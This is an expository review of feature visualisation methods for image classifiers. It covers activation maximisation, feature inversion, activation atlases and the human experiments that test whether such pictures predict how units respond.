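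The strongest regulariser is a second network, trained to draw realistic images from a short code. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator G whose code h has 4,096 numbers. The optimiser adjusts h, not the pixels, to maximise a(G(h)), so it can only reach images that G can draw. The results have natural colours and coherent objects. Weaker regularisers tend to give scattered pieces of bell pepper instead of one whole pepper, which led Nguyen and colleagues to ask whether the classifier had learned the shape of a pepper or only local details such as shiny green skin. A generator that draws whole peppers hides the evidence for the second possibility. Fel and colleagues avoid such generators because nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study.

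### Realism can bring the correlations back

Nguyen and colleagues interpret activation maximisation as a search for images that both excite the unit and are probable, with the penalty serving as −log p(x). In the earlier two-pixel example, the unit was relu(x₁) and the images were Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8 between the pixels. The average was (0.5, 0.4), although x₂ has no effect on the unit. Activation maximisation with the L2 penalty ½(x₁² + x₂²) correctly gives (1, 0).

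We now replace the L2 penalty with one that matches the dataset, R(x) = ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels. Up to a constant, this is −log p(x) for these images. Setting the gradient to zero gives x = Σ(1, 0)ᵀ = (1, 0.8), which has the same proportions as the average. The second pixel is nonzero again, entirely because of the regulariser.

Zhu and Cangelosi say that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. The boat example supports this claim only when the regulariser encodes no information about which things appear together in photographs. More realistic regularisers can restore the water under the boat even if the water doesn't cause the unit to respond.

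### Feature inversion

Feature inversion uses the same machinery with a different target. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, take a photograph x₀, record the activations Φ(x₀) of one layer, and then start from noise and look for an image that reproduces them:

x* = argmin [‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)]

The regulariser or the starting point determines whatever the layer has discarded. Suppose the layer computes only |x₁| from a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂), and the recorded activation is 1. Every image with x₁ = 1 or x₁ = −1 matches, whatever x₂ is. Adding a weak L2 penalty gives an image very close to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The layer determines the magnitude of x₁, the starting point determines its sign, and the penalty sets x₂ to 0.

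Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their activations at each layer of a copy of AlexNet. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognisable but became fuzzier with depth. Those from the last layers contained similar parts in new arrangements, such as several flamingos of different sizes where the photograph had one. Runs that started from different noise produced different pictures, and the differences between these show what information the layer discards.

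For the final layer, the average error was 8.5% of the typical distance between the activations of two photographs. It fell to 5.3% with a total variation penalty 100 times weaker. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that considerably weaker penalties still gave very accurate inversions, but that the pictures barely resembled natural images. This is probably the clearest evidence that a picture's natural look comes from the regulariser and is a poor guide to how well the picture matches the activations.

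Other researchers train a network to perform the inversion. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered the colours and rough contours of images from the higher layers of a classifier, and even from its predicted class probabilities. Mahendran and Vedaldi warn that such a network may return an average of all the images that match. For |x₁| = 1, a network trained to minimise squared pixel error on images with random signs would return (0, 0), whose activation is 0. (Activation atlases also combine inversion with averaging, but they average the activations before they invert them.)

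### One extreme image out of many

The main advantage over averaging is that each step changes the pixels according to their effect on the unit. Everything in the finished picture comes from the unit, the regulariser or the random start, and anyone can feed the picture back into the network to check that it excites the unit. The method also doesn't need to blend examples, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars can yield a picture of a cat or a car.

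Regions that don't affect the target also tend to go blank. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted only the central 5 × 5 positions of a layer, the visible content sometimes covered much less than the full receptive field. This fits the theory that pixels near the edge of the field have little influence. An average of crops would fill those margins with whatever usually surrounds the object.

However, the picture shows an extreme. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) observe in *Don't trust your eyes* that visualisations usually produce much higher activations than natural images do. A picture that drives a unit to 50 may not explain much about how the unit behaves between 0 and 10, where its activations for photographs lie. The picture may not be specific to the unit either. Nguyen and colleagues note that maximising the score for "hartebeest", an antelope, is likely to raise the score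 for "impala" as well, sometimes above the hartebeest score.

The reconstructed image is also only one optimum. In the |x₁| example, two runs from different starts find both answers. But Nguyen and colleagues report that in real networks, different random starts often converge on similar images even when the unit responds to several kinds of thing. One remedy penalises similarity between the images. Another activates two units at once, so that "bird" with "apron" and "bird" with "candles" give two different birds. These remedies have had limited success, and someone still has to decide how different two images should be.

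### Whether networks process these pictures like photographs

Geirhos and colleagues propose a check that goes beyond the unit's own activation. If a visualisation for the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They tested this on Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), visualising its class outputs with the method from *Feature Visualization*. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a visualisation and those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled this correlation so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

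Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a picture made for "cat" was hardly more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

I think the result is serious but the conclusion is somewhat too broad, because it rests on one network and one method. Even a picture that isolates the feature that matters should score below 1, since it leaves out the grass and sofas that cat photographs share. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but the mismatch extends to layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, and missing backgrounds seem unlikely to explain all of that. They describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for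 a method to be faithful. They also show that visualisations can be decoupled from a network's normal behaviour, so a convincing picture does not guarantee that the unit responds to photographs as the picture suggests.

Geirhos and colleagues prove limits on what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation. Suppose we know the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and both of those activations. For any new image, we can guess that the activation is midway between the two, and we will be wrong by at most half the range. They prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network, is piecewise linear, or never decreases as a pixel gets brighter. In general, we can't even be sure whether the activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

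Two units can have identical visualisations but respond very differently to the same input. Suppose each unit takes a single pixel with a value between 0 and 1. Unit A's output rises linearly from 0 to 0.9 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.1, then linearly to 1 as the pixel goes from 0.1 to 1. Unit B's output rises linearly from 0 to 0.1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.9, then linearly to 1 as the pixel goes from 0.9 to 1. Both units have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so their visualisations are identical. When the pixel is 0.5, however, A outputs about 0.94 and B about 0.06.

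A guarantee has to cover the worst case, but units in trained networks may behave much better than that. The theorem therefore doesn't show that visualisations are uninformative in practice, which experiments with people would have to test. It does show that a picture isn't necessarily informative just because it is the true maximum. Much the same applies to the top-ranked crops behind the Neuron Feature, which also come from the upper end of the unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. For future methods, they suggest either building networks with a more restricted structure or moving away from activation maximisation.

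### Matching real images instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until the activations in each channel of several layers have the same distribution as in a set of real reference images. The references are either random images of a class or the patches that most excite a neuron. Endlessly repeating one pattern would worsen the match, because it would produce more high activations than real images do.

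The target distribution is an average taken by rank instead of by position, which avoids blur. Suppose a channel has four positions, and two reference images give the activations (0, 0, 0, 8) and (6, 0, 0, 2). Averaging by position gives (3, 0, 0, 5), which weakens both peaks. VITAL first sorts each list, to (0, 0, 0, 8) and (0, 0, 2, 6), and then averages by rank, which gives (0, 0, 1, 7). This preserves the strong peak even though it was in a different place in each image. The optimiser then pulls the picture's highest activation towards 7 and its second highest towards 1, wherever they are. However, this only loosely constrains how the parts are arranged, and the supplement to *VITAL* shows animals with unrealistic structure.

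The table gives results for pictures of ResNet50's classes. CLIP is a separate network that matches images to text, and DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics.

| Source of the images | ResNet50 picks the intended class | CLIP picks the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
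| Photographs that ResNet50 classifies correctly | 100% by selection | 69.1% |

In a study with 58 participants, people also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately. MACO's low scores need some caution, because Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of its pictures for a closely related network. Each method does better in its inventors' own tests, so settings and implementation probably matter a great deal.

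We would also expect recognisable pictures from a method that copies the statistics of real images of the class. VITAL would probably do well on a check like that of Geirhos and colleagues, because it optimises for something close to what the check measures. The references strongly influence the picture. When Görgün and colleagues used their most heavily corrupted references, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of the pictures to the intended class.

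Görgün and colleagues can weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, as estimated by the attribution method layer-wise relevance propagation, to remove content that merely accompanies the cause. They do this for inner neurons, where a neuron that responds to ears might otherwise yield a picture with grass in it. The picture is then only as faithful as the attribution method. They leave the weighting out of their standard pictures for class outputs. When they applied it to "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and only the cap and its colouring remained. They describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning, with the stemmed mushroom being easier to interpret but less faithful.

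The supplement also reports a test on 90 inner neurons of ResNet50, comparing each neuron's response to the generated pictures with its response to the 50 real images that excite it most. VITAL's pictures produced the higher activation in about 56% of comparisons, the Fourier method's in 31% and MACO's in 26%. The Fourier method and MACO are designed to maximise a neuron's activation, yet their pictures usually excited it less than the real images did. Geirhos and colleagues, who also used a ResNet50, found instead that visualisations produced much higher activations than natural images. Differences in settings may explain the conflict.

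## Averaging hidden activations and turning the average into an image

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) starts activation maximisation from averages of real images, which gives more varied pictures than random starts do. Activation atlases instead average a layer's activations over many images, then optimise an image to match each average.

### Starting from the mean of a cluster

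Nguyen and colleagues start with the images that excite a unit, which for a class output are all of the roughly 1,300 training images of that class. They run each image through a variant of AlexNet, record the 4,096 activations of a late layer, and compress these to 50 numbers. They then use t-SNE to place similar images close together on a plane, and divide the plane into ten clusters. For each cluster, they average the pixels of the 15 images nearest the centre and run activation maximisation from that mean image, so they use the hidden activations only to choose which images to average together.

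Clustering reduces the blending of different causes of a unit's activation. For the bell pepper unit, one cluster produces an image of a single red pepper on a white background, another produces yellow peppers, and another produces green peppers on the plant. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that without this guidance, different areas of the image drift towards different kinds of pepper. The mean of a cluster is still blurred, but the optimiser replaces the blur with new detail.

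They also started the optimiser from blends of two photographs from different clusters. It usually produced one kind of image or the other rather than a hybrid, so a sharp, coherent picture can come from a mixed average.

The starting image can also leave traces that have nothing to do with the unit. For the unit |x₁|, with a mean image of (0.2, 0.6) and no penalty on x₂, gradient ascent increases x₁ but leaves x₂ at 0.6. Similarly, the total variation penalty that Nguyen and colleagues use would not remove a plain blue background. In one of their examples, the mean image for "milk can" has a blurry brown surface, and the finished picture shows a milk can on a table. Such pictures are weak evidence for their conclusion that classifiers learn the global structure and context of objects, because the mean image supplied much of the layout and colour.

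We learn more about a unit from pictures that depart from their starting image. Maximising the ostrich unit produced ostriches even from the mean of a cluster of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes. Maximising "fishing reel" from a picture of a fish on grass added more fish instead of reels, which suggests that fish raise the reel score. Maximising one unit in an earlier layer produced something like a turtle with goggles from both human faces and cars. The images that activated this unit included turtles, scuba divers, bells and trucks. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether it responds to all of these or to something they share, such as a round outline.

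### Averaging the activations of a cluster

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, average the hidden activations themselves. They take the 100 images that activate a neuron in the network Inception V3 most strongly, cluster them by their activations across the layer's 2,048 channels, and average the activations in each cluster. Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes. Visualising the neuron gave nothing recognisable, but visualising the two mean vectors gave round shapes with a stem cavity for one and large green areas like sports pitches for the other.

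The number of clusters depends on a distance threshold. For a neuron that responds to underwater scenes and scuba divers, one threshold gives two clusters and a higher one merges them. *PURE* (2024) finds that clustering by activation can also go wrong when most of a neuron's top images belong to one class, because their activations are similar.

O'Mahony and colleagues report that the images in a cluster have activations much closer to their mean vector than to the neuron's own direction. We would expect this of almost any cluster, since its mean is calculated from those same activations. Neuron 35 contributes only one of the vector's 2,048 entries. If photographs of apples tend to activate a channel for leaves, the picture generated from the mean may contain leaves even though neuron 35 does not respond to them. The picture shows what the apple images have in common throughout the layer,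 which may differ from what activates the neuron.

### Building an activation atlas

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues set out to map a whole layer instead of a single unit. They ran one million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). At each position in a convolutional layer, the activations of all the channels form a vector of perhaps 512 numbers. They kept one vector per image, from a random position away from the edges.

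Carter and colleagues then used UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to arrange the million vectors on a plane. They drew a grid over it, averaged the original high-dimensional vectors in each cell, and used a form of feature inversion to make a picture of each average. In a middle layer, the pictures change gradually across the grid from animal heads to fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and water.

If v is the mean vector of a cell and h is the vector that the image being optimised produces, the optimiser maximises

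score = (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h·v) cosⁿθ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. With n = 0, this is the ordinary dot product, which can reward a strong activation in the wrong direction. Suppose v = (1, 1), and one image produces (10, 0) while another produces (4, 4). The dot products are 10 and 8, so the first image wins. With n = 4, the first score falls to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, because the angle is 45 degrees, while the second stays at 8.

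This objective differs from the inversion of Mahendran and Vedaldi, which tries to reproduce the target vector exactly. Doubling v doubles the score of every image and leaves the best image unchanged, so the picture does not depend on the length of the mean. It therefore cannot show when the mean is short because the averaged vectors point in different directions. The picture can also be extreme, like those from activation maximisation, because larger activations in the direction of v always score higher.

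Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, made atlases of small networks and included two controls. They could not interpret the pictures from an untrained network, and averaging raw digit images gave less clear pictures than averaging a trained network's activations. The atlas's appearance therefore depends on what the network has learned, not only on the regulariser.

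However, an atlas can show what a layer encodes without showing which parts of it affect the output. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained two networks to classify digits that they had shifted sideways by various amounts. One network had 20 neurons in the layer before the output and reached 96.0% accuracy, while the other had 2,048 and reached 96.8%. The wide network's atlas arranged each digit in a ring according to how far it had moved, but the narrow network's atlas showed no clear sign of this. Since the narrow network did nearly as well, the task evidently doesn't require this information, and the wide network may not use it.

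### Class labels on the cells

To connect the atlas to the output, Carter and colleagues compute an attribution for each activation vector h and each class c:

attribution = h · ∇ₕ logit_c

To attribute a class score to an activation vector, the method multiplies each activation by the gradient of the score with respect to it and adds up the products. In the last layer before the class scores, the score depends linearly on the activations, so the attribution is the vector's exact contribution. In earlier layers it is an approximation. Carter and colleagues average the attributions over all the vectors in a cell and label the cell with the class that has the highest average.

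Attributions can cancel, as gradients can. If the same h has an attribution of 2 in one image and −2 in another because its surroundings differ, the average is 0. Carter and colleagues report that in early layers the averages are very small and the labels are fairly arbitrary, because textures without context are weak evidence of the class.

A label names the class that the activations support most, which may differ from what the picture shows. Some cells that show only water carry labels such as "starfish" and "hippopotamus". The label also leaves out other classes that the activations support. One group of cells with windows strongly supports "fireboat" but supports "streetcar" even more. A fireboat is recognisable at this layer from the combination of windows, a crane and water, which no single label can express.

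### The patch test

Carter and colleagues used these attributions to compare similar classes. Among the activations that contributed more to "great white shark" than to "grey whale", they found one whose picture looked like a baseball. They suspected that the network used the same feature for a ball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top prediction changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

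They then tried ten sample patches per comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. This rose to about 1 in 2 when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size. They also compared the patches with random noise to check that the patches weren't just covering up evidence for the original class.

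This is better evidence than a convincing picture, because the network could have ignored the patches. It shows that some cells point to features that can change the output. We can't tell from it how often they do, because people chose which comparisons and patches to try. Carter and colleagues caution that many comparisons reveal no such patches, that some pictures in the atlas may have no effect, and that they tested only one network. The 1 in 2 figure is also a best case, because an image counted as a success if any of several placements worked.

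The patches were photographs, not the atlas pictures, so the test doesn't establish that each picture accurately represents its mean vector. It would be more direct to check whether the baseball patch produces activations close to those in the baseball cell. A successful patch also doesn't show that the network normally recognises sharks by features that resemble stitching. It may only have to shift the prediction between two classes that the network already confuses.

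Later work supports this last concern. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search for patches on another network, ResNet18. They found working patches for all nine of the earlier attacks they knew of, including three from the atlas study, and in most cases the patches had features similar to those of the originals. The weaknesses are therefore not limited to InceptionV1, but they can be found without an atlas.

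In a wider search, Casper and colleagues paired each class with the five classes that the network most often confused it with. Of 50,000 patches, 6.9% changed the network's answer to the intended class in at least half of the trials. For patches cut from photographs of the intended class, the figure was 10.4%. Between clothing and traffic objects, which look quite different, only one patch in 1,000 met that threshold. The published atlas examples all involve similar classes (the others are snorkel and scuba diver, and frying pan and wok), where a patch is most likely to succeed.

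Another option is to change the hidden activations directly. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, uses pictures only to describe groups of internal features and tests the groups by intervening on them. In all 48 settings, intervening on the groups selected as most important to the prediction reduced the network's margin for its answer more than intervening on random groups did. A similar test of atlas cells would not rely on a person to turn a picture into a patch.

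### Grid size, sample and layout

The picture for a cell can leave out what a minority of its activations represent. Suppose 90 activation vectors in a cell are (1, 0), representing water, and 10 are (0, 1), representing ducks. Their mean is (0.9, 0.1), only about 6 degrees from the water direction, so the picture will probably show water and no ducks. A finer grid might separate the two. Carter and colleagues compare the grid to histogram bins and acknowledge that the wrong grid size can hide important features in the averages.

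An atlas also depends on its sample. It can only show activations that occur in the chosen images, and taking one random position from each image favours things that cover a large area. If a small object occupies 3 of the 100 positions in each photograph that contains it, the sample will include it from only about 3% of those photographs. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough, but a larger sample would not correct this imbalance.

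The layout determines which activations share a cell, and both the atlas and multifaceted feature visualisation use it to decide what to average. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) warns that t-SNE and UMAP can severely distort data and introduce spurious clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an extreme case in which small, deliberate changes to 200 almost equidistant points produced very different UMAP layouts. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) advises against using two-dimensional layouts for further analysis and recommends clustering in more dimensions.

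Carter and colleagues tried clustering the original vectors, but preferred the grid because the pictures from clusters were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". They also wanted a map that people could zoom into. Both are reasonable grounds for choosing an interface, but the first is a judgement of how plausible the pictures looked. The less attractive pictures might have represented the activations more faithfully.

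A map of averages also hides how the network combines features. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) instead applies sparse autoencoders to DINOv2, a vision transformer. They approximate each activation vector as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary of more than 32,000. A vector for a duck on water could contain one pattern for the duck and another for the water, whereas an atlas would have to assign the vector to a single cell.

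### Means that no image produces

Even a correctly computed mean of activations may not match the activations of any image. Suppose a layer has two channels that depend only on one pixel x, whose value can be positive (light) or negative (dark). The first channel returns max(0, x) and the second returns max(0, −x). A light pixel with x = 2 gives the vector (2, 0), and a dark pixel with x = −2 gives (0, 2). Their mean is (1, 1), which no value of x can produce because x would have to be positive and negative at once.

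An optimiser will still return a picture. If it minimises the squared distance to (1, 1), the best values are x = 1 and x = −1, which give (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angle-weighted objective also treats light and dark equally, so which one appears depends on the starting point. The picture clearly shows a light pixel or a dark one, but nothing in it indicates that half of the activations came from the other kind. In a real network with a larger receptive field, the optimiser might instead produce both features side by side, a combination that never occurred in the dataset.

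Later layers can respond to such a mean in ways they never respond to real images. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − |h₁ − h₂|) returns 0 for (2, 0) and (0, 2), but 1 for their mean, (1, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a network that only become active in this way. The labels on an atlas avoid this particular problem because Carter and colleagues compute attributions from real activations and then average the attributions.

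It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Vectors in the same cell should usually be similar, which keeps their mean close to real activations. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) found in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that class regions in the hidden layers of trained networks are approximately convex, so the average of two activations from one class will often fall in the region for that class. This doesn't guarantee that any image produces the average.

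Feeding the finished image back into the network partly checks whether it matches the mean activation. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) notes that an image's activations can differ substantially from the target, because inputs that excite one feature usually excite others too. A large difference might mean that no image can produce the mean activation, or that the optimiser failed. Measuring the distance from the mean to the nearest real activation, and showing the image crops whose activations were averaged, would help to distinguish these explanations.

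## How well each kind of picture predicts a unit's responses

Several groups have shown people pictures that supposedly describe a unit and asked them to predict its response to new photographs. Feeding a picture back into the network tests only whether the picture excites the unit. Asking for predictions is also stricter than asking whether a picture looks clear, because the predictions can be wrong. However, the results depend on the viewer as well as the picture. A faithful picture that nobody can read would fail, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that people can also do well for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

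### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the responses of GoogLeNet channels, measured by each channel's mean activation. Participants had to pick which of two photographs strongly excited a channel, when the other barely excited it. The screen also showed nine reference pictures that excite the channel and nine that do not. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

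The references were either photographs or synthetic images made by the method from *Feature Visualization*. Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and were close to chance with no references. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but participants did better with photographs in both experiments. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants scored only slightly higher on channels picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones.

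Photographs have an advantage here because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to test on photographs, but it doesn't show that participants learned what drives the unit. Someone who mistakes a bird detector for a branch detector will still usually choose correctly if most of the photographs that excite the unit contain both birds and branches.

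### Choosing between two occlusions

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which this mistake should lower a participant's score. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered part of it with a 90 × 90 pixel square of uniform colour. They tried every position for the square and kept the two that gave the highest and lowest activation. Participants then chose which of these two covered images excited the unit more. If covering the branch lowers the activation from 10 to 9 and covering the bird lowers it to 2, a participant who thinks the unit detects branches will choose wrongly.

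The experiment used 18 channels of GoogLeNet and five groups of 50 crowd workers. One group saw synthetic images, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture of both, and one saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The fifth saw no reference images. Accuracy was 67 to 68% with synthetic images, 66 to 67% with the other three kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others.

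| Task | Photographs | Synthetic images | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph, with 9 exciting and 9 unexciting references (10 people) | 92% | 82% | close to 50% |
| The same task (23 people) | 91% | 72% | not given |
| Which photograph, with 1 exciting reference (23 people) | 73% | 64–65% | not given |
| Which occlusion, with 9 exciting references (50 people per group) | 66–67% | 67–68% | 60% |

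Even the gain over showing no references may overstate how much the pictures helped. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a participant could score 63% without knowing anything about the unit, either by always choosing the image whose main object was less covered or by always choosing the image whose hidden region had less contrast. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

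The task may be hard for reasons unrelated to the pictures. If the feature is larger than the square or appears twice, no single square can remove it, so the two activations may be close. Participants tended to score higher when the activations were further apart. Accuracy varied greatly between units, with one below chance and a few very high.

The result still counts against the claim, made by Zhu and Cangelosi among others, that optimised images separate causes from things that merely accompany them. The images may do so, but people could not use this to make better predictions than they made from photographs. Photographs also no longer did better than optimised images, as they had in the first task. We would expect this if some of their earlier advantage came from accompanying content like the branch, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

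### Extreme and ordinary responses

Both experiments used photographs that produced extreme responses in each unit. Borowski and colleagues chose such photographs to measure the best performance possible with the pictures, and cautioned that the results might not hold for less extreme images.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested that while investigating whether larger networks have more interpretable units. They gave the two-photograph task to more than 1,900 people, covering 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images. Accuracy with photographs as references was about 80%, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved it. Photographs beat synthetic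 images in every network where both were tried. (The transformers had no synthetic condition, for want of a generally accepted way to make the images.)

For two of the networks, the researchers made the task harder by keeping the same references but taking the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very end. Accuracy with photographs as references dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. A response at the 99th percentile is still unusually strong, ranking 500th in a set of 50,000 photographs. Units that people found easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy in the harder ones.

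Some drop is inevitable because the two activations are closer together. Suppose someone estimates each photograph's activation with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5. They choose correctly 92% of the time if the true activations are 10 and 0, but only 61% of the time if they are 4 and 2, even though their understanding of the unit hasn't changed.

Another possible explanation is that the unit responds to different things at different strengths, such as strongly to cats and moderately to cars. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong responses. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, since responses to cats and cars could overlap enough to form one smooth distribution. Either way, an accuracy of 92% on extreme responses is little evidence of how well the same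 pictures predict ordinary ones, and the proof by Geirhos and colleagues gives no reason to assume that they predict them well.

The same problem affects work on verbal descriptions of units. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object to the usual practice of checking a description only against a unit's top images. By that standard, "animal" perfectly describes a dog unit, even if cats never excite it. They instead ask people whether the concept appears in images from across the whole dataset, and correlate the answers with the activations. Most concepts are rare, so few random images would contain them. Choosing informative images more often, and correcting for this in the calculation, cut the number of labels needed about thirtyfold. In a comparable test of pictures, people would predict activations over the whole range.

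### Getting the right answer by elimination

In the two-photograph task, participants can also succeed by learning what does not excite the unit. If all the unexciting references show corn and one test photograph shows corn, the other must be the answer. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments stressed that the unexciting references had been important to their decisions.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters by replacing the exciting references with photographs ranked around 25,000th of 50,000, which should reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. The 2023 study had reported 83% and 80% for these networks, so the ResNet is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer about 26. Colin and colleagues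 conclude that the networks' ranking reverses.

That conclusion depends on subtracting the baselines. If we instead calculate the share of the remaining errors that the real references removed, the two networks are practically tied, at 57.5% for the ResNet (23 of a possible 40 points) and 56.9% for the transformer (26.4 of 46.4). The experiment convincingly shows that raw scores are inflated by different amounts in different networks, but it doesn't show which of these two is easier to understand.

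Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two images so that participants couldn't answer by elimination. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active in them, and a synthetic picture made with MACO. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance, a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86, while four widely used general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. DINOv2 had the lowest score, but in a companion task people were more confident describing its features in words than describing any other model's, so a feature can evidently seem clear to people who can't predict where it will appear.

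The correct answers for the clicks came from RISE heatmaps, which are averages over random masks and may be unfaithful. Rescoring the clicks with a different attribution method broadly preserved the order of the models. Everyone saw all three kinds of reference together, so we can't tell from this study which kind helped.

### Replacing the participant with a similarity measure

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet with people would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look that is trained on human judgements. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a test photograph q to the nine references in a set E. If q⁺ and q⁻ are the exciting and unexciting test photographs, and E⁺ and E⁻ the two sets of references, the estimated probability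 of a correct choice is

p = σ(α{[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and α sets how steeply the probability rises. Suppose q⁺ has similarities of 0.6 to the exciting references and 0.3 to the unexciting ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The expression in braces is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, and with α = 5 the probability is 0.88. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks for the same unit.

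*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed an earlier automated measure and urged researchers to check such measures against large human experiments. Zimmermann and colleagues checked their score against the data from the nine networks. It correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. A correlation of 0.80 is close to the highest that could be expected for individual units, because about 30 answers per unit give only a rough estimate of human accuracy. They then used the score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. As predicted, 236 new participants did best on the easy units and worst on the hard ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

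The automated score made it possible to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of roughly −0.5). Much of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units. During the training of a ResNet-50, the average score peaked after the first pass through the data, then fell while accuracy continued to rise. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, then replaces them with more complex ones.

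The score has the same weaknesses as the task it imitates. It rewards a test photograph for looking unlike the references that activate the unit weakly, just as a person can choose by elimination. It is also high whenever a unit's top photographs look alike and differ from its bottom ones, so a unit that responds to birds can score highly because its top photographs all show branches. Even an untrained network scores above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The score predicts human success at the task, but its agreement with people doesn't show whether they succeeded for the right reason.

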